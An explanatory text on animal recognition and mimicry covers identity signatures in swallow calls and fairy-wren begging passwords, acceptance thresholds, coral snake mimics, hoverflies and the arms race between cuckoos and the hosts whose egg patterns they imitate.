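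### Ruffs, queleas and house finches

Dale and colleagues compared these predictions with the plumage of three birds. Male ruffs are sandpipers that display to females from tiny, crowded courts, and red-billed queleas are African weaverbirds that nest in dense colonies. Both vary greatly in colour. Among 77 ruffs, the correlation between the shade of the neck feathers and the shade of the head tufts was only 0.14, which could easily be chance. Among 573 queleas, the correlation between mask shade and body colour was 0.003. House finches nest further apart, and their redness signals condition. Among 548 males, the correlation between redness and the size of the coloured patch was 0.57.

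Diet also affects colour differently in the two species. Captive queleas on a basic diet grew the full range of colours found in the wild. Captive house finches fed seeds all turned a similar drab yellow, and all turned bright red when keepers added the pigments that colour the feathers to their food.

Researchers already suspected what each species' plumage was for, so the comparison illustrates the theory better than it tests it. Colour could also be uncorrelated with health without signalling identity. Dale and colleagues had some more direct evidence from an unpublished observation that captive ruffs were more aggressive towards neighbours whose plumage the experimenters had altered.

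In contrasting identity markers with quality signals, they assumed that honest signals of quality must be costly, which later work on unequal costs has undermined. Their prediction that identity markers should depend less on condition does not rely on that assumption. *Multiple signaling functions of song in a polymorphic species* reports such a pattern in white-throated sparrows, whose song pitch seems to identify the singer but is unrelated to body size or fitness.

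### How much a signature can hold

A trait is a good signature if it differs a great deal between individuals and very little from one occasion to the next in the same individual. Beecher (1990), in *The Evolution of Parent-Offspring Recognition in Swallows*, describes a measure that combines the two:

*H* = log₂(total spread / spread within one individual),

where both spreads are standard deviations. Suppose the length of a chick's call has a standard deviation of 8 milliseconds across the population and 2 milliseconds within one chick. The ratio is 4, so call length carries 2 bits, as much as a marker with four clearly separate values. A second, independent trait with the same ratio adds another 2 bits. The total of 4 bits is enough for 2⁴, or 16, individuals.

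Traits that vary together carry some of the same information, so adding their bits would count it twice. Beecher avoids this by converting the measurements into uncorrelated combinations, called principal components, and adding up the information in those.

"Enough for 16" describes the best case, in which each individual has a different signature. If 16 chicks each received one of 16 possible signatures at random, any given chick would have a 62% chance of sharing its signature with at least one other. Reducing that chance to about 1% would require about 1,500 possible signatures, or between 10 and 11 bits. The measure also holds only if the receiver notices every difference.

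### Swallows in colonies and swallows on their own

Beecher's group used the measure to test whether animals have more distinctive signatures when they need them more. Bank swallows and cliff swallows nest in crowded colonies, where fledglings mix and parents have to pick out their own. Barn swallows and northern rough-winged swallows mostly nest apart, and a chick in the nest almost certainly belongs there.

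The calls of cliff swallow chicks carried 8.74 bits of information about identity, and those of barn swallow chicks 4.57. With the extra 4.17 bits, the cliff swallow's call could distinguish roughly 20 times as many individuals. Call length alone shows the difference: it varied 3.6 times as much across all chicks' calls as within one chick's calls in cliff swallows, but only 2.1 times as much in barn swallows. Medvin, Stoddard and Beecher (1993) later published the full comparison and again put the difference at about four bits.

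Cliff swallows may also hear calls better. To test this, the researchers hand-reared two cliff swallows, two barn swallows and a starling, and trained them to peck for food after one chick's call but not after another's. On average, all five birds learned to tell cliff swallow chicks apart in fewer sessions than barn swallow chicks. The difference therefore lies largely in the calls, although two birds of each swallow species are too few to rule out some difference in hearing.

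In the field, the researchers swapped chicks that were about to fly and checked whether the new parents accepted them. They also hid the chicks and set up two loudspeakers near the nest, one playing the calls of the parent's own young and the other playing the calls of strangers.

| Species | Nesting | Strange chicks accepted | Own chicks accepted | Parents that preferred their own chicks' calls |
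|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank swallow | Colonial | 22% | 100% | 12 of 12 |
| Cliff swallow | Colonial | Not tested | Not tested | 7 of 7 |
| Rough-winged swallow | Mostly apart | 100% | 100% | 2 of 5 |
| Barn swallow | Mostly apart | 42% | 58% | 8 of 13 |

The barn swallow acceptance figures are low partly because the researchers counted a chick as accepted only if it was in the nest the next day, and some chicks had probably flown off by themselves. The comparison is small, with only two pairs of species, but unlike in earlier comparisons, the same group studied all four species with similar methods.

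Rough-winged swallows can tell chicks apart, but they still accept strangers in their nest. When the researchers put a bank swallow chick in a rough-winged swallow's nest, the parents accepted it in all six trials, even though it looked and sounded different from their own. But when the researchers swapped whole broods between neighbouring burrows, rough-winged parents soon found their own chicks next door and fed them there. Beecher suggests that they normally follow the rule "Feed any chick you find in your nest", using the chick's location as the marker.

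Bank swallow parents also rely on location at first to identify their chicks, but later stop doing so. Beecher, Beecher and Hahn (1981), in *Parent-Offspring Recognition in Bank Swallows*, found that parents accepted strange chicks aged up to 15 days and began to reject them at 16 to 17 days. The chicks replace their immature begging call with a distinctive one at 15 to 17 days, just before location becomes unreliable.

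### The fairy-wren's password

A host bird can't use location to tell a cuckoo chick from its own, because the cuckoo hatches in the host's nest. The superb fairy-wren, a small Australian songbird, has this problem with Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo. Colombelli-Négrel, Hauber and colleagues (2012) discovered in *Embryonic Learning of Vocal Passwords in Superb Fairy-Wrens* that the female calls to her eggs and that her chicks later beg with a key element of her call.

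*Nestling Begging Calls Resemble Maternal Vocal Signatures* (Kleindorfer, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) describes the call in more detail. The call lasts about 1.2 seconds, and the female gives it from roughly the tenth day of incubation until the eggs hatch around the fourteenth. It has two types of element, A and B. The chicks' begging resembles the B element, which differs consistently from one female to another.

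A chick might inherit its begging call or learn it in the egg. To separate the two, the researchers moved eggs between nests, 22 of them according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mother Birds Teach Their Eggs a Secret Feed Me Password*. Chicks from the moved eggs begged most like their foster mother and less like their genetic mother, so they had learned much of the call. Cuckoo chicks' calls were the least similar. In a separate experiment, the researchers played begging calls to adult wrens, which responded more to the calls of chicks hatched in their own nest than to those of other wrens or cuckoos. Colombelli-Négrel and colleagues concluded that the learned element works as a password that exposes cuckoo chicks.

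But a cuckoo embryo in the same nest can hear the call too. *A Mother's Secret Password*, a summary of the research, reports that the researchers favour lack of time as the explanation for why the cuckoo doesn't learn the password. A wren embryo hears the call for about five days and a cuckoo embryo for only about two, which is apparently too short to learn it.

The evidence that embryos learn is stronger than the evidence that the password protects against cuckoos. Kleindorfer and colleagues played artificial calls to superb fairy-wren eggs and found that the embryos' heart rates changed more in response to B elements than A elements. Across eight related species, chicks copied the B element more closely if their mother called more slowly. This fits the idea that slow calls are easier to learn, although slow-calling mothers may differ in other ways.

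Few cuckoos were laying eggs at the site of the 2012 study. National Geographic's *Fairy Wrens Teach Secret Passwords to Unborn Chicks* cites earlier work by the biologist Naomi Langmore, in which only 40% of superb fairy-wrens abandoned nests containing a cuckoo. If every parent checked the password and no cuckoo could produce it, that percentage should be higher. Kleindorfer suggested that the advantage may alternate between wrens and cuckoos, as wrens become better or worse at recognising their signatures and cuckoos at mimicking them.

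The learned call may signal a chick's quality as well as its identity. Kleindorfer and colleagues note that red-backed fairy-wren chicks that copy the call more accurately get more food from their parents. Parents might favour accurate copies because the chicks that make them are in better condition.

### Copying, overhearing and higher rewards

A distinctive marker prevents accidental confusion. A cliff swallow chick's call carries 8.74 bits of identity information, so a parent with perfect hearing would mistake a stranger's call for a given chick's only about once in 400 tries. But distinctiveness doesn't protect against an impostor that can perceive and reproduce the marker. In the swallow experiments, every bank swallow and cliff swallow parent preferred the loudspeaker playing its own chicks' calls.

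Most animals cannot reproduce another individual's signal the way a loudspeaker can. A ruff, for example, can see his neighbour's plumage but cannot grow feathers to match it. Dale and colleagues warn that intruders could copy flexible behavioural signals, which they consider one reason learned signatures should be rarer than inherited ones.

A secret marker also needs variety, because it is safe only while impostors don't know which version to produce. If all fairy-wren mothers taught the same call element, cuckoos could evolve to produce it without hearing it. Newly hatched bronze-cuckoos already beg much like fairy-wrens in general, so a chick has only the differences between families left to learn.

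Using a password also exposes it to copying. A wren chick repeats its password whenever it begs, so a nestmate could learn it. But the bronze-cuckoo chick throws the wren chicks out of the nest, so it can copy only the adults. Superb fairy-wren mothers usually stop giving the call on the day the eggs hatch. Red-backed fairy-wren mothers may continue for another six days, which would give a cuckoo chick more time to listen.

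A cuckoo might also find the password by trial and error. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* reports that when researchers moved young bronze-cuckoos from fairy-wren nests to buff-rumped thornbill nests, the chicks' begging became very similar to that of young thornbills over the following days. If a chick keeps whatever variation brings it more food, its foster parents' responses reveal the password, and the defence depends on how many attempts they allow. With 16 equally likely passwords, a single guess succeeds about 6% of the time, and eight different guesses succeed half the time.

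The rough-winged swallow's rule of feeding any chick in its nest works because strange chicks rarely have a reason to go there. The marker, being in the nest, is neither distinctive nor secret, and any chick that can reach the nest can fake it. If the flight to another nest is dangerous, a chick with parents of its own may do better to wait for them to feed it. An orphan has much more to gain from a meal and may risk the trip, even though the marker is no easier for it to fake.

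Some rough-winged swallows nest at the edges of bank swallow colonies, and Beecher's group saw them feeding bank swallow chicks that had flown into their nests. Those chicks had parents nearby and gained perhaps a few meals. A young cuckoo gains its entire upbringing from being accepted, because its own parents never feed it.

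## Mimicry and the receiver's two errors

In mimicry, a mimic imitates a marker that truly belongs to a model, and a receiver responds to the imitation as it would to the model. When a cuckoo chick begs like a fairy-wren chick, the cuckoo is the mimic, wren chicks are the models, and the wren parents are the receivers.

Biologists often classify mimicry by what the mimic gains. In protective mimicry, it gains safety. The scarlet kingsnake of the southeastern United States is harmless, but it has red, black and yellow rings much like those of the venomous eastern coral snake, and predators that avoid coral snakes tend to avoid kingsnakes too. This kind of protective mimicry is called Batesian mimicry, after the naturalist Henry Bates, who proposed it in 1862. In aggressive mimicry, the mimic gains a meal. Some female fireflies imitate the flashes that females of another species use to answer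 males, then eat the males that arrive. In parasitic mimicry, the mimic gains another animal's labour, as the cuckoo does when other birds raise its young.

Mimicry would not work if the marker were much harder for the mimic to produce than for the model. Red and yellow scales do not depend on having venom, so a kingsnake can presumably grow them as easily as a coral snake can. The mimic's success then depends on how receivers respond to the marker.

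### The receiver's rule

A receiver can make two errors. It can accept a mimic, which leaves it worse off by *A* than rejecting the mimic would, or reject a true bearer, which leaves it worse off by *R* than accepting the bearer would. Let *m* be the share of mimics among the individuals the receiver meets. The receiver observes a marker *x*, which a true bearer shows with probability *p*ₜ(*x*) and a mimic with probability *p*ₘ(*x*).

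If the receiver rejects everyone who shows *x*, it loses (1 − *m*) · *p*ₜ(*x*) · *R* per meeting on average. If it accepts them all, it loses *m* · *p*ₘ(*x*) · *A*. It should therefore accept when rejecting would lose more, which is when

*p*ₜ(*x*) / *p*ₘ(*x*) > *mA* / ((1 − *m*)*R*).

The left side is how many times more likely the marker is to come from a true bearer than from a mimic. It has to exceed the right side.

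Suppose *A* is 10 and *R* is 1. If 5% of individuals are mimics, the factor is 0.53, so the receiver should accept even a marker that a mimic is almost twice as likely to show as a true bearer, because true bearers outnumber mimics by 19 to 1. If 20% are mimics, the factor is 2.5, and the receiver should reject many markers that it was right to accept at 5%, although neither the markers nor its ability to read them has changed.

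A perfect mimic shows every version of the marker as often as its model does, so the left side is always 1. The receiver then does best to accept everybody when *m* is below *R*/(*A* + *R*), which is one in eleven with these numbers, and to reject everybody when *m* is higher. The parent in the begging game had a similar break-even point, when four in five beggars were false.

### Reeve's acceptance threshold

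A guard bee can reject any bee whose odour differs from her template by more than a certain amount. If a larger mismatch always makes a stranger more likely, this rule gives the same result as working out ratios of probabilities, which she presumably does not do. In 1989 the biologist Kern Reeve published models of where this acceptance threshold should lie in several situations, including a guard at a nest and a female looking for a single mate. *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020) explains that the best threshold depends on how often the animal meets each kind of individual, on the consequences of accepting or rejecting them, and on how those consequences combine. Reeve wrote about recognition within a species, but *The action component of recognition systems* (Liebert and Starks, 2004) applied the same framework to recognition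 between species.

To see how the threshold moves, suppose mismatches follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for true bearers and 2 for mimics. With *A* at 10 and *R* at 1, the rule gives the following results.

| Share of mimics | Largest mismatch accepted | True bearers accepted | Mimics accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.32 | 91% | 25% |
| 20% | 0.54 | 71% | 7% |

Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. The honeybee guards in Sheffield behaved much like this when robbing began. If the bees' odours followed bell curves too, the acceptance figures imply that the guards tightened their threshold by 0.6 to 0.75 standard deviations, while the odours of nestmates and strangers stayed roughly half a standard deviation apart.

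Scharf and colleagues, including Reeve, reviewed tests of Reeve's predictions. Of 361 papers that cited the 1989 models, 45 derived a hypothesis from them. The results agreed with the prediction in 79.5% of cases, disagreed in 9.1% and agreed partly in the rest. This is a good record, though the review counted papers rather than combining their measurements, and journals may be less likely to publish failed predictions. Most of the tests also concerned the simplest guard model.

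One of the failures is hard to explain by a moving threshold. Paper wasps whose nests contained a parasitic wasp made more of both errors, whereas shifting the threshold in either direction should have reduced one of them. Scharf and colleagues suggest that the parasites may interfere with their hosts' recognition.

### Why receivers put up with some fraud

In the first row of the table, the receiver does best with a threshold that lets in one mimic in four, and it loses 0.21 per meeting on average. If it tightened the threshold until only 1% of mimics got in, it would turn away 63% of true bearers and lose 0.60, more than the 0.50 it would lose by accepting everyone. So an animal that is regularly fooled isn't necessarily bad at recognition.

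The case for tolerance is much stronger when the model is deadly. Here "accepting" a snake's rings means leaving the snake alone. A predator that accepts a kingsnake's rings misses a meal, while one that rejects a coral snake's may die. If *A* is 1 and *R* is 100, predators should spare even perfect mimics until the mimics outnumber their models by more than 100 to 1.

Mimics still do worse as they become more common. In the table, each mimic's chance of acceptance falls from 25% to 7% when the mimics' share quadruples, so the number of successful mimics per 1,000 individuals the receiver meets rises only from about 12 to about 14. This is frequency dependence, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. A new mimic does well while it is rare, but its success makes it more common, which makes receivers more suspicious. The model suffers too, since receivers now reject 29% of true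 bearers instead of 9%.

Some male swordtail fish have a spot that makes them look like females. Scharf and colleagues cite a study in which other males left them alone when females were common and imitators were rare, as the rule predicts. The ground snake, a small North American species, has four colour patterns, one of which resembles a coral snake's. According to the University of Michigan's *Mimicking venomous snakes*, the biologists Alison Davis Rabosky and Christian Cox found that selection favours each pattern only when it is rare. This applies even to the plain brown pattern, so mimicry is probably not the whole explanation. Predators may, for instance, get better at spotting whichever pattern they see most.

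### Fake snakes in Arizona and the Carolinas

If predators spare kingsnakes because they look like coral snakes, the protection should disappear where there are no coral snakes. Pfennig, Harcombe and Pfennig, in *Coral snake mimics are protected only when they occur with their model*, called this a critical but untested prediction and tested it. They used about 1,200 plasticine replicas at 40 sites, according to UT Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001). Coral snakes lived at 14 of the 24 sites in Arizona and 8 of the 16 in the Carolinas.

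Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine, describes how the team put out replicas in threes, tied to a nail so that predators could not carry them off. One had a kingsnake's rings, one had the same colours in lengthwise stripes, and one was plain brown. The striped replica tested whether predators simply avoid bright colours. After about a month, the team collected the replicas, and Karin Pfennig scored the tooth marks without knowing where each replica had been. If predators ignored the pattern, a third of the attacks would fall on ringed replicas.

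In Arizona, the ringed replicas received about 13% of the attacks where coral snakes lived and about 50% where they did not. Published figures for the Carolinas differ. Endeavors reports 65% for North Carolina outside the coral snake's range, while Wong, in *Snake Study Supports Survival of the Mimics*, quotes David Pfennig as saying about 50% outside the range and about 6% inside it. On either account, predators avoided the rings only where coral snakes lived.

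The figures of 50% and 65% are well above a third, so where there were no coral snakes, a ringed snake was worse off than a brown one, perhaps because rings are easier to see. It is puzzling that ringed kingsnakes live in such places, and UT Austin reports that the experiment did not fully explain why they do.

The researchers found the same pattern in two regions with different species of kingsnake, and in Arizona it appeared between mountain sites no more than about three miles apart. Attacks on ringed replicas also increased gradually with altitude and latitude as coral snakes became rarer. These results make it less likely that the pattern comes from other differences between places with and without coral snakes that affect predators. A more important limitation is that the tooth marks came mainly from mammals, such as foxes, raccoons and occasionally bears. The replicas lay mostly in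 forest, where hawks were unlikely to find them.

Coral snake mimicry nevertheless remained controversial because the distribution and abundance of many supposed mimics did not seem to fit the theory. Davis Rabosky, Cox and colleagues (2016) combined data on the ranges, colours and ancestry of all New World snakes, and their title states the main result: *Coral snakes predict the evolution of mimicry across New World snakes*.

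The acceptance rule also implies that a mimic can be less accurate where its model is common. Kikuchi and Pfennig (2009) tested this using replicas with patterns intermediate between those of a camouflaged snake and a coral snake. Predators attacked these replicas less where coral snakes were common.

The reverse may have happened in the Carolina Sandhills, where nobody has seen a coral snake since 1960. PBS's *How the Kingsnake Is Still Fooling Predators into Thinking It’s Venomous* reports that the kingsnakes there have come to resemble coral snakes more closely in the decades since. If the local predators still avoided coral snakes but had become harder to fool, only the best mimics would have escaped them. This could not last, because predators that gain nothing by avoiding ringed snakes should eventually stop avoiding them.

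### Hoverflies that hardly look like wasps

Many hoverflies, which are harmless, look like wasps or bees, but some of the imitations are poor. In *A comparative analysis of the evolution of imperfect mimicry*, Penney, Hassall and colleagues (2012) investigated why selection has not improved them. They photographed specimens of 38 hoverfly species and ten species of wasps and bees. Twenty-one volunteers rated how closely each hoverfly resembled a wasp, a honeybee and a bumblebee, from 1 to 10. The team also measured each insect's proportions and colours and calculated how much each hoverfly differed from its likely models. They enlarged the photographs to show every insect at the same length and divided the body measurements by head width, so a fly could not score well just by being big.

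The ratings and the measurements had a correlation of 0.56, and in other work pigeons ranked hoverflies much as people did, so the poor mimics do not look poor only to humans. No species fell midway between two models, as one would expect if poor mimics were compromises resembling several insects at once.

Larger species were better mimics. The correlation between body size and accuracy was 0.68 using the volunteers' ratings and 0.63 using the measurements, and the link remained after the researchers allowed for shared ancestry. Penney and colleagues suggest that small flies are under less pressure to improve their mimicry because they are less nutritious.

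In the receiver's rule, a small fly makes *A* small. Suppose half of the striped insects a bird meets are flies and half are wasps, and the bird loses 10 by attacking a wasp. If it loses 1 by missing a small fly, it should attack only when the insect's appearance is more than ten times as likely in a fly as in a wasp. If it loses 5 by missing a large fly, the threshold drops to twice as likely. A crude imitation may therefore be enough to protect a small fly but not a large one.

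The same pattern could have other explanations. A closer resemblance to wasps might interfere with something else a fly needs, such as keeping warm, and selection would then be less likely to favour it in small flies. Wasps and bees also tend to be larger, so birds might recognise small flies by their size and eat them however good their stripes are. The evidence on abundance is weaker than the evidence on size. The rule implies that common mimics need to be more accurate, but across 11 field surveys, three of the four average correlations between abundance and accuracy were within 0.1 of zero. The fourth, at 0.22, was in the predicted direction.

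### Who wins the arms race

So far the marker has stayed the same while receivers adjusted to it, but over many generations mimics can become more accurate, true bearers more distinctive and receivers more perceptive. Sheehan and Reeve (2020), in *Evolutionarily stable investments in recognition systems explain patterns of discrimination failure*, modelled this as a tug-of-war in which all three put in effort that lowers their fitness in other ways. Apart from a small constant, the probability that the receiver chooses the true bearer over the mimic is the combined effort of the receiver and the true bearer divided by the total effort of all three.

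When each party's effort is the best reply to the others', this probability is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *jk*).

Here *k* is the mimic's gain from a mistake divided by the true bearer's gain from correct recognition, and *j* is how often a mimic competes with a true bearer divided by how often a true bearer competes with a mimic. If both have the same amount at stake, but every mimic competes with a true bearer and only one true bearer in twenty competes with a mimic, then *j* is 20 and the receiver chooses correctly less than 5% of the time. If both compete equally often and the true bearer has four times as much at stake, the receiver chooses correctly 80% of the time.

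This helps to explain why swallows in colonies recognise their chicks so well, since a strange chick gains little more than a meal when a parent mistakes it for its own. Sheehan and Reeve compare the result to the "life-dinner principle", which holds that prey should often invest more in escaping than predators invest in catching them, because the prey risks losing its life and the predator only its dinner.

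The receiver's stake does not appear in the formula because, when a receiver with more to lose tries harder, the true bearer reduces its own effort by the same amount. This assumes the two efforts are interchangeable, which seems doubtful. For example, a predator's sharper eyesight is not an obvious substitute for a change in a coral snake's rings. The receiver's stake does matter if the true bearer has so little to gain that it makes no effort.

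The tug-of-war description leaves out how quickly each party can change, which also matters. A receiver that can move its threshold quickly, as honeybee guards can, has a great advantage. Some predators avoid coral snake patterns from birth, and this inherited avoidance can change only over generations.

Models that rely on a warning pattern may be even slower to change. *Butterfly mimicry rings run in circles* (2023) describes two views of how they evolve. On one view, mimics evolve towards their models' pattern faster than the models can evolve away from it, because predators are more likely to attack a model that departs from the established pattern. On the other, mimics harm their models so much that selection favours models that look different, and the mimics then evolve to match them. Good evidence supports the first view in many natural cases. A coral snake with green rings, for example,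 would be easy to tell from a kingsnake, but predators would have neither learned nor inherited a tendency to avoid it.

An unusual egg pattern is useful as long as the bird that laid the egg can recognise it. In *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system*, Dixit, Lund and colleagues (2023) studied the tawny-flanked prinia, an African songbird, and the cuckoo finch, which lays eggs in the prinia's nests. Over 50 years, the appearance of the finch's eggs evolved towards that of the prinia's eggs, while the prinia's eggs evolved away, and the researchers detected no improvement in the match.

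## Cuckoo eggs and host recognition

The cuckoo finch is one of about a hundred bird species that lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the owners to raise the young. Biologists call these species brood parasites and call the nest owners hosts. In the best-known species, the common cuckoo of Europe and Asia, the female visits a small songbird's nest while the songbird is still laying, removes an egg and lays one of her own. The cuckoo chick usually hatches first and pushes the other eggs and chicks out of the nest. The hosts lose their whole brood and spend weeks feeding the cuckoo chick.

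A host that recognised the strange egg could throw it out, or abandon the nest and start again. Hosts that did so would leave more descendants than hosts that accepted any egg, so rejection would spread. Rejection would in turn favour cuckoos whose eggs looked like the hosts'. As the match improved, a host would do better if her eggs closely resembled one another and differed from those of other females of her species. *Are Cuckoos Maximizing Egg Mimicry by Selecting Host Individuals* (Antonov, Stokke and colleagues, 2012) describes this as a more advanced stage of the arms race, in which eggs vary less within a clutch (the eggs in one nest) and more between clutches.

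### Model eggs

Each female common cuckoo lays one type of egg. Females that specialise in the same host species form a host race, and in most host races the eggs look like the host's. One exception is the host race that uses dunnocks in Britain, which lays pale, speckled eggs although dunnock eggs are plain blue.

In a 1988 study, Michael Brooke and Nicholas Davies tested whether the hosts' behaviour explains such differences. They put model eggs in the nests of several host species, which let them give every species an egg that matched badly. Real cuckoo eggs would have been a poor test, since a host might keep one either because it accepts any egg or because the imitation is good. The main result, as summarised in Ayala's *Articles Alert*, is that cuckoos lay better imitations where the host species is more discriminating. Dunnocks accepted models that looked nothing like their own eggs,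 so a cuckoo that used dunnock nests would have gained nothing by laying blue eggs.

This pattern fits the idea that rejection drives mimicry, but good mimicry would also favour more discriminating hosts, so each probably influences the other. The early work relied on human judgements of how similar two eggs looked. *Pattern mimicry of host eggs by the common cuckoo* (2010) instead used digital image analysis and a model of bird vision to study eight host species. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, cite both studies as evidence that cuckoos facing stronger rejection lay better imitations.

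Cuckoos themselves might also have selected for mimicry. If a second cuckoo visits a nest that already contains a cuckoo egg, she gains by removing that egg instead of one of the host's, so a cuckoo egg that looks like the host's is safer. Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, considered this but thought the evidence weak.

A host may notice a foreign egg and still leave it in the nest. *Egg‐Inspection Frequency Predicts Egg Recognition but Not Ejection in a Cuckoo Host* (2026) reports that how often hosts inspect their eggs predicts whether they recognize a foreign egg, but not whether they eject it. A host that suspects an egg may still do best to keep it, since she could throw out her own by mistake. Hosts are more likely to reject a foreign egg when the risk of parasitism is high, as the acceptance rule implies.

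### Egg signatures

Suppose a host species lays 20 equally common types of egg, and the cuckoo lays the same types in the same proportions. An egg's type then gives no clue to which species laid it. But each host female lays only one type, so if she rejects all the others, a cuckoo egg in a randomly chosen nest survives one time in 20. The "true bearers" in the acceptance rule are then her own eggs, not those of her whole species, and her type is 20 times as common among her own eggs as among cuckoo eggs.

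If her clutch varied across four types, she would have to accept all four to keep her own eggs, and one cuckoo egg in five would survive. Egg signatures, like those in chicks' calls, therefore have to be consistent as well as distinctive.

In a 2014 study, Mary Caswell Stoddard, Rebecca Kilner and Christopher Town looked for such signatures among common cuckoo hosts. They wrote a program, NaturePatternMatch, that finds distinctive local features in a photograph of an egg, which roughly correspond to its individual markings. It describes each feature as a list of numbers so that it can compare eggs. They counted a signature as recognisable if the program could use it to match an egg to the rest of its clutch. The hosts facing the best cuckoo mimicry had the most recognisable patterns, but species achieved this in different ways, and some signatures worked without being especially complex.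 Although the program was designed to imitate how animals recognise patterns, a warbler may not find the same patterns easy to recognise.

The tawny-flanked prinia's eggs vary much more than those of most hosts of the common cuckoo. The background may be blue, white, red or olive-green, and the markings vary too. Claire Spottiswoode and Martin Stevens tested which differences prinias notice by replacing one egg in a nest with an egg from another prinia's nest. *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?* (2025) lists the differences that predicted rejection in their work: colour, how the markings were spread over the egg, their size, and how much one size of marking dominated. Real cuckoo finch eggs also differed most from prinia eggs in these traits, so prinias were using the most informative differences.

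*Visual complexity of egg patterns predicts egg rejection according to Weber's law* adds complexity to the list. Under Weber's law, observers notice proportional differences, so an increase in complexity from 10 to 15 would be as noticeable to a prinia as one from 40 to 60.

### Variety or a sharp eye

A host can defend itself by laying unusual eggs or by noticing small differences between eggs. Each defence makes the other less necessary, so Spottiswoode and Stevens expected hosts that were good at one to be worse at the other. They compared three African warblers that live side by side at one site in Zambia. For each pair of eggs, they combined ten measurements of colour, brightness and pattern into a single distance. The average distance between eggs from different clutches measures how varied a species' eggs are.

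| Host | Variety of host eggs | Variety of cuckoo finch eggs | Ability to notice differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tawny-flanked prinia | 0.65 | 0.55 | Lowest |
| Rattling cisticola | 0.46 | No current parasite | Intermediate |
| Red-faced cisticola | 0.38 | 0.40 | Highest |

The species with the most varied eggs needed the largest difference before it rejected an egg. When Spottiswoode and Stevens simulated cuckoo finches laying at random, the prinia's varied eggs and the red-faced cisticola's sharper discrimination protected the two species about equally well.

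The comparison covers only three species. The researchers measured discrimination by how different the rejected eggs were, but they had more strongly differing eggs to offer prinias than cisticolas, which weakens the measure. They tried to limit this problem by choosing difficult matches for every species. The figure for cuckoo finch eggs in red-faced cisticola nests comes from only seven eggs.

The rattling cisticola rejects foreign eggs even though none of the more than 200 breeding records from the site since 1969 includes a parasitised nest. Spottiswoode and Stevens think the species was a host there in the past, which would mean that a defence can persist after the parasitism that caused it stops.

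### Fifty years of prinia eggs

If a rare egg type protects the prinias that lay it until cuckoo finches evolve matching eggs, the appearance of both species' eggs should keep changing. In a 2012 study, Spottiswoode and Stevens compared eggs from the same part of Zambia over about 40 years. Both species' eggs had become more varied in colour, and cuckoo finch eggs matched the colours of prinia eggs from their own period better than those from another period.

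Dixit and colleagues later measured the complexity of the patterns on 414 prinia eggs and 162 cuckoo finch eggs, each from a different clutch. Prinia eggs had more complex patterns on average. Patterns on eggs photographed from 2012 onwards were roughly 16% more complex than those on eggs collected up to 2002, and this increase did not clearly differ between the species. Using complexity alone, the researchers correctly identified the species of 72% of the older eggs and 70% of the recent ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

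Something other than the arms race might have changed both species' eggs. Dixit and colleagues consider predators an unlikely cause, because the main ones at the site are snakes, which hunt mostly by smell and heat. A warming climate should have favoured simpler patterns, since dark markings absorb heat. The study's measure covers only one aspect of appearance. Prinia eggs always have fine scribbles of pigment that cuckoo finch eggs lack, so a person who knows what to look for can reliably tell the two apart.

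### The drongo and the African cuckoo

Nobody has found such a giveaway on the eggs of the African cuckoo, which parasitises the fork-tailed drongo. Drongo eggs range from white to reddish-brown and may be plain, speckled or blotched, and the cuckoo's eggs vary in the same way. Researchers at the Zambian study site sometimes failed to notice a cuckoo egg until it hatched. In *When perfection isn't enough*, Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023) investigated whether signatures still protect a host against imitation this good.

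They first measured how well the eggs of the two species matched. To compare background colours, they estimated how the eggs would stimulate the colour receptors in a drongo's eye, using data from peafowl, whose eyes are similar in the relevant respect. They expressed differences in units of the smallest difference a bird should be able to see. The average cuckoo and drongo eggs differed by 0.12 units in colour and 0.56 in brightness, too little for a drongo to notice if these estimates are right.

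The patterns were nearly as close. Of four measures, only the extent and spread of the markings differed significantly, probably because blotched eggs were more common among cuckoos. A statistical method that used colour and pattern together assigned 65% of cuckoo eggs and 67% of drongo eggs to the right species, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A similar method correctly assigned 87% of cuckoo finch eggs and 73% of prinia eggs.

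Lund and colleagues then tested which eggs drongos reject. In 114 nests, they replaced one egg with an egg from another drongo and checked for four days whether it disappeared. Where possible, they chose an egg similar to the host's own, because drongos would have rejected nearly all randomly chosen eggs, and that would have shown little about how different an egg must be before drongos reject it. Even so, the drongos rejected 76 of the 114 eggs.

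No single trait predicted these decisions as well as the overall difference in pattern, which combined five measurements. This makes sense when the mimic matches the species as a whole. Whether speckles or their absence makes an egg stand out depends on the host's own clutch, so neither can serve as a general warning sign. Prinias, by contrast, can rely on particular traits because cuckoo finch eggs differ from theirs in consistent ways.

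Lund and colleagues used the experiments to derive a formula that gives the probability of rejection for any difference in pattern. They applied it to 1,000 random pairings of a real cuckoo egg with a real drongo egg. The predicted rejection rate was 93.7%.

To isolate the effect of variety, they repeated the calculation for imaginary populations in which every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo the average cuckoo egg. The predicted rejection rate fell to 35.9%. Variety between females reduces a cuckoo egg's chance of acceptance from 64% to 6%, assuming that drongos with uniform eggs would be no stricter than real ones. Cuckoo eggs vary just as drongo eggs do, but this does not help an individual cuckoo, because she lays one type of egg in the nests of drongos whose eggs differ from one another.

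She could escape the problem by choosing nests where the eggs look like hers, but Antonov and colleagues point out that she would need to know what her own eggs look like. Cuckoo finches apparently do neither, since they lay in prinia nests regardless of the prinia's egg type.

The 93.7% rejection rate is a prediction based on only 28 cuckoo eggs, rather than a count of rejected eggs, and differences in pattern explained only about 30% of the variation in the drongos' decisions. The rate is also hard to believe because it would leave cuckoos with so few chicks. At that rate, if a female lays 20 eggs a year, drongos accept an average of 1.26. Only about a fifth of drongo nests survive to fledging, so she produces about one fledged chick every four years, or two in a lifetime of eight or nine years. That would keep the population steady only if almost every chick survived to breed.

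African cuckoos are nevertheless fairly common. Lund and colleagues suggest that the drongos at their site may be unusually good at defending themselves and that cuckoos keep arriving from places where hosts are easier to fool. The true rejection rate may also be lower than predicted. The comparison between varied and uniform eggs is more reliable than either percentage alone, because both calculations use the same eggs and the same formula.

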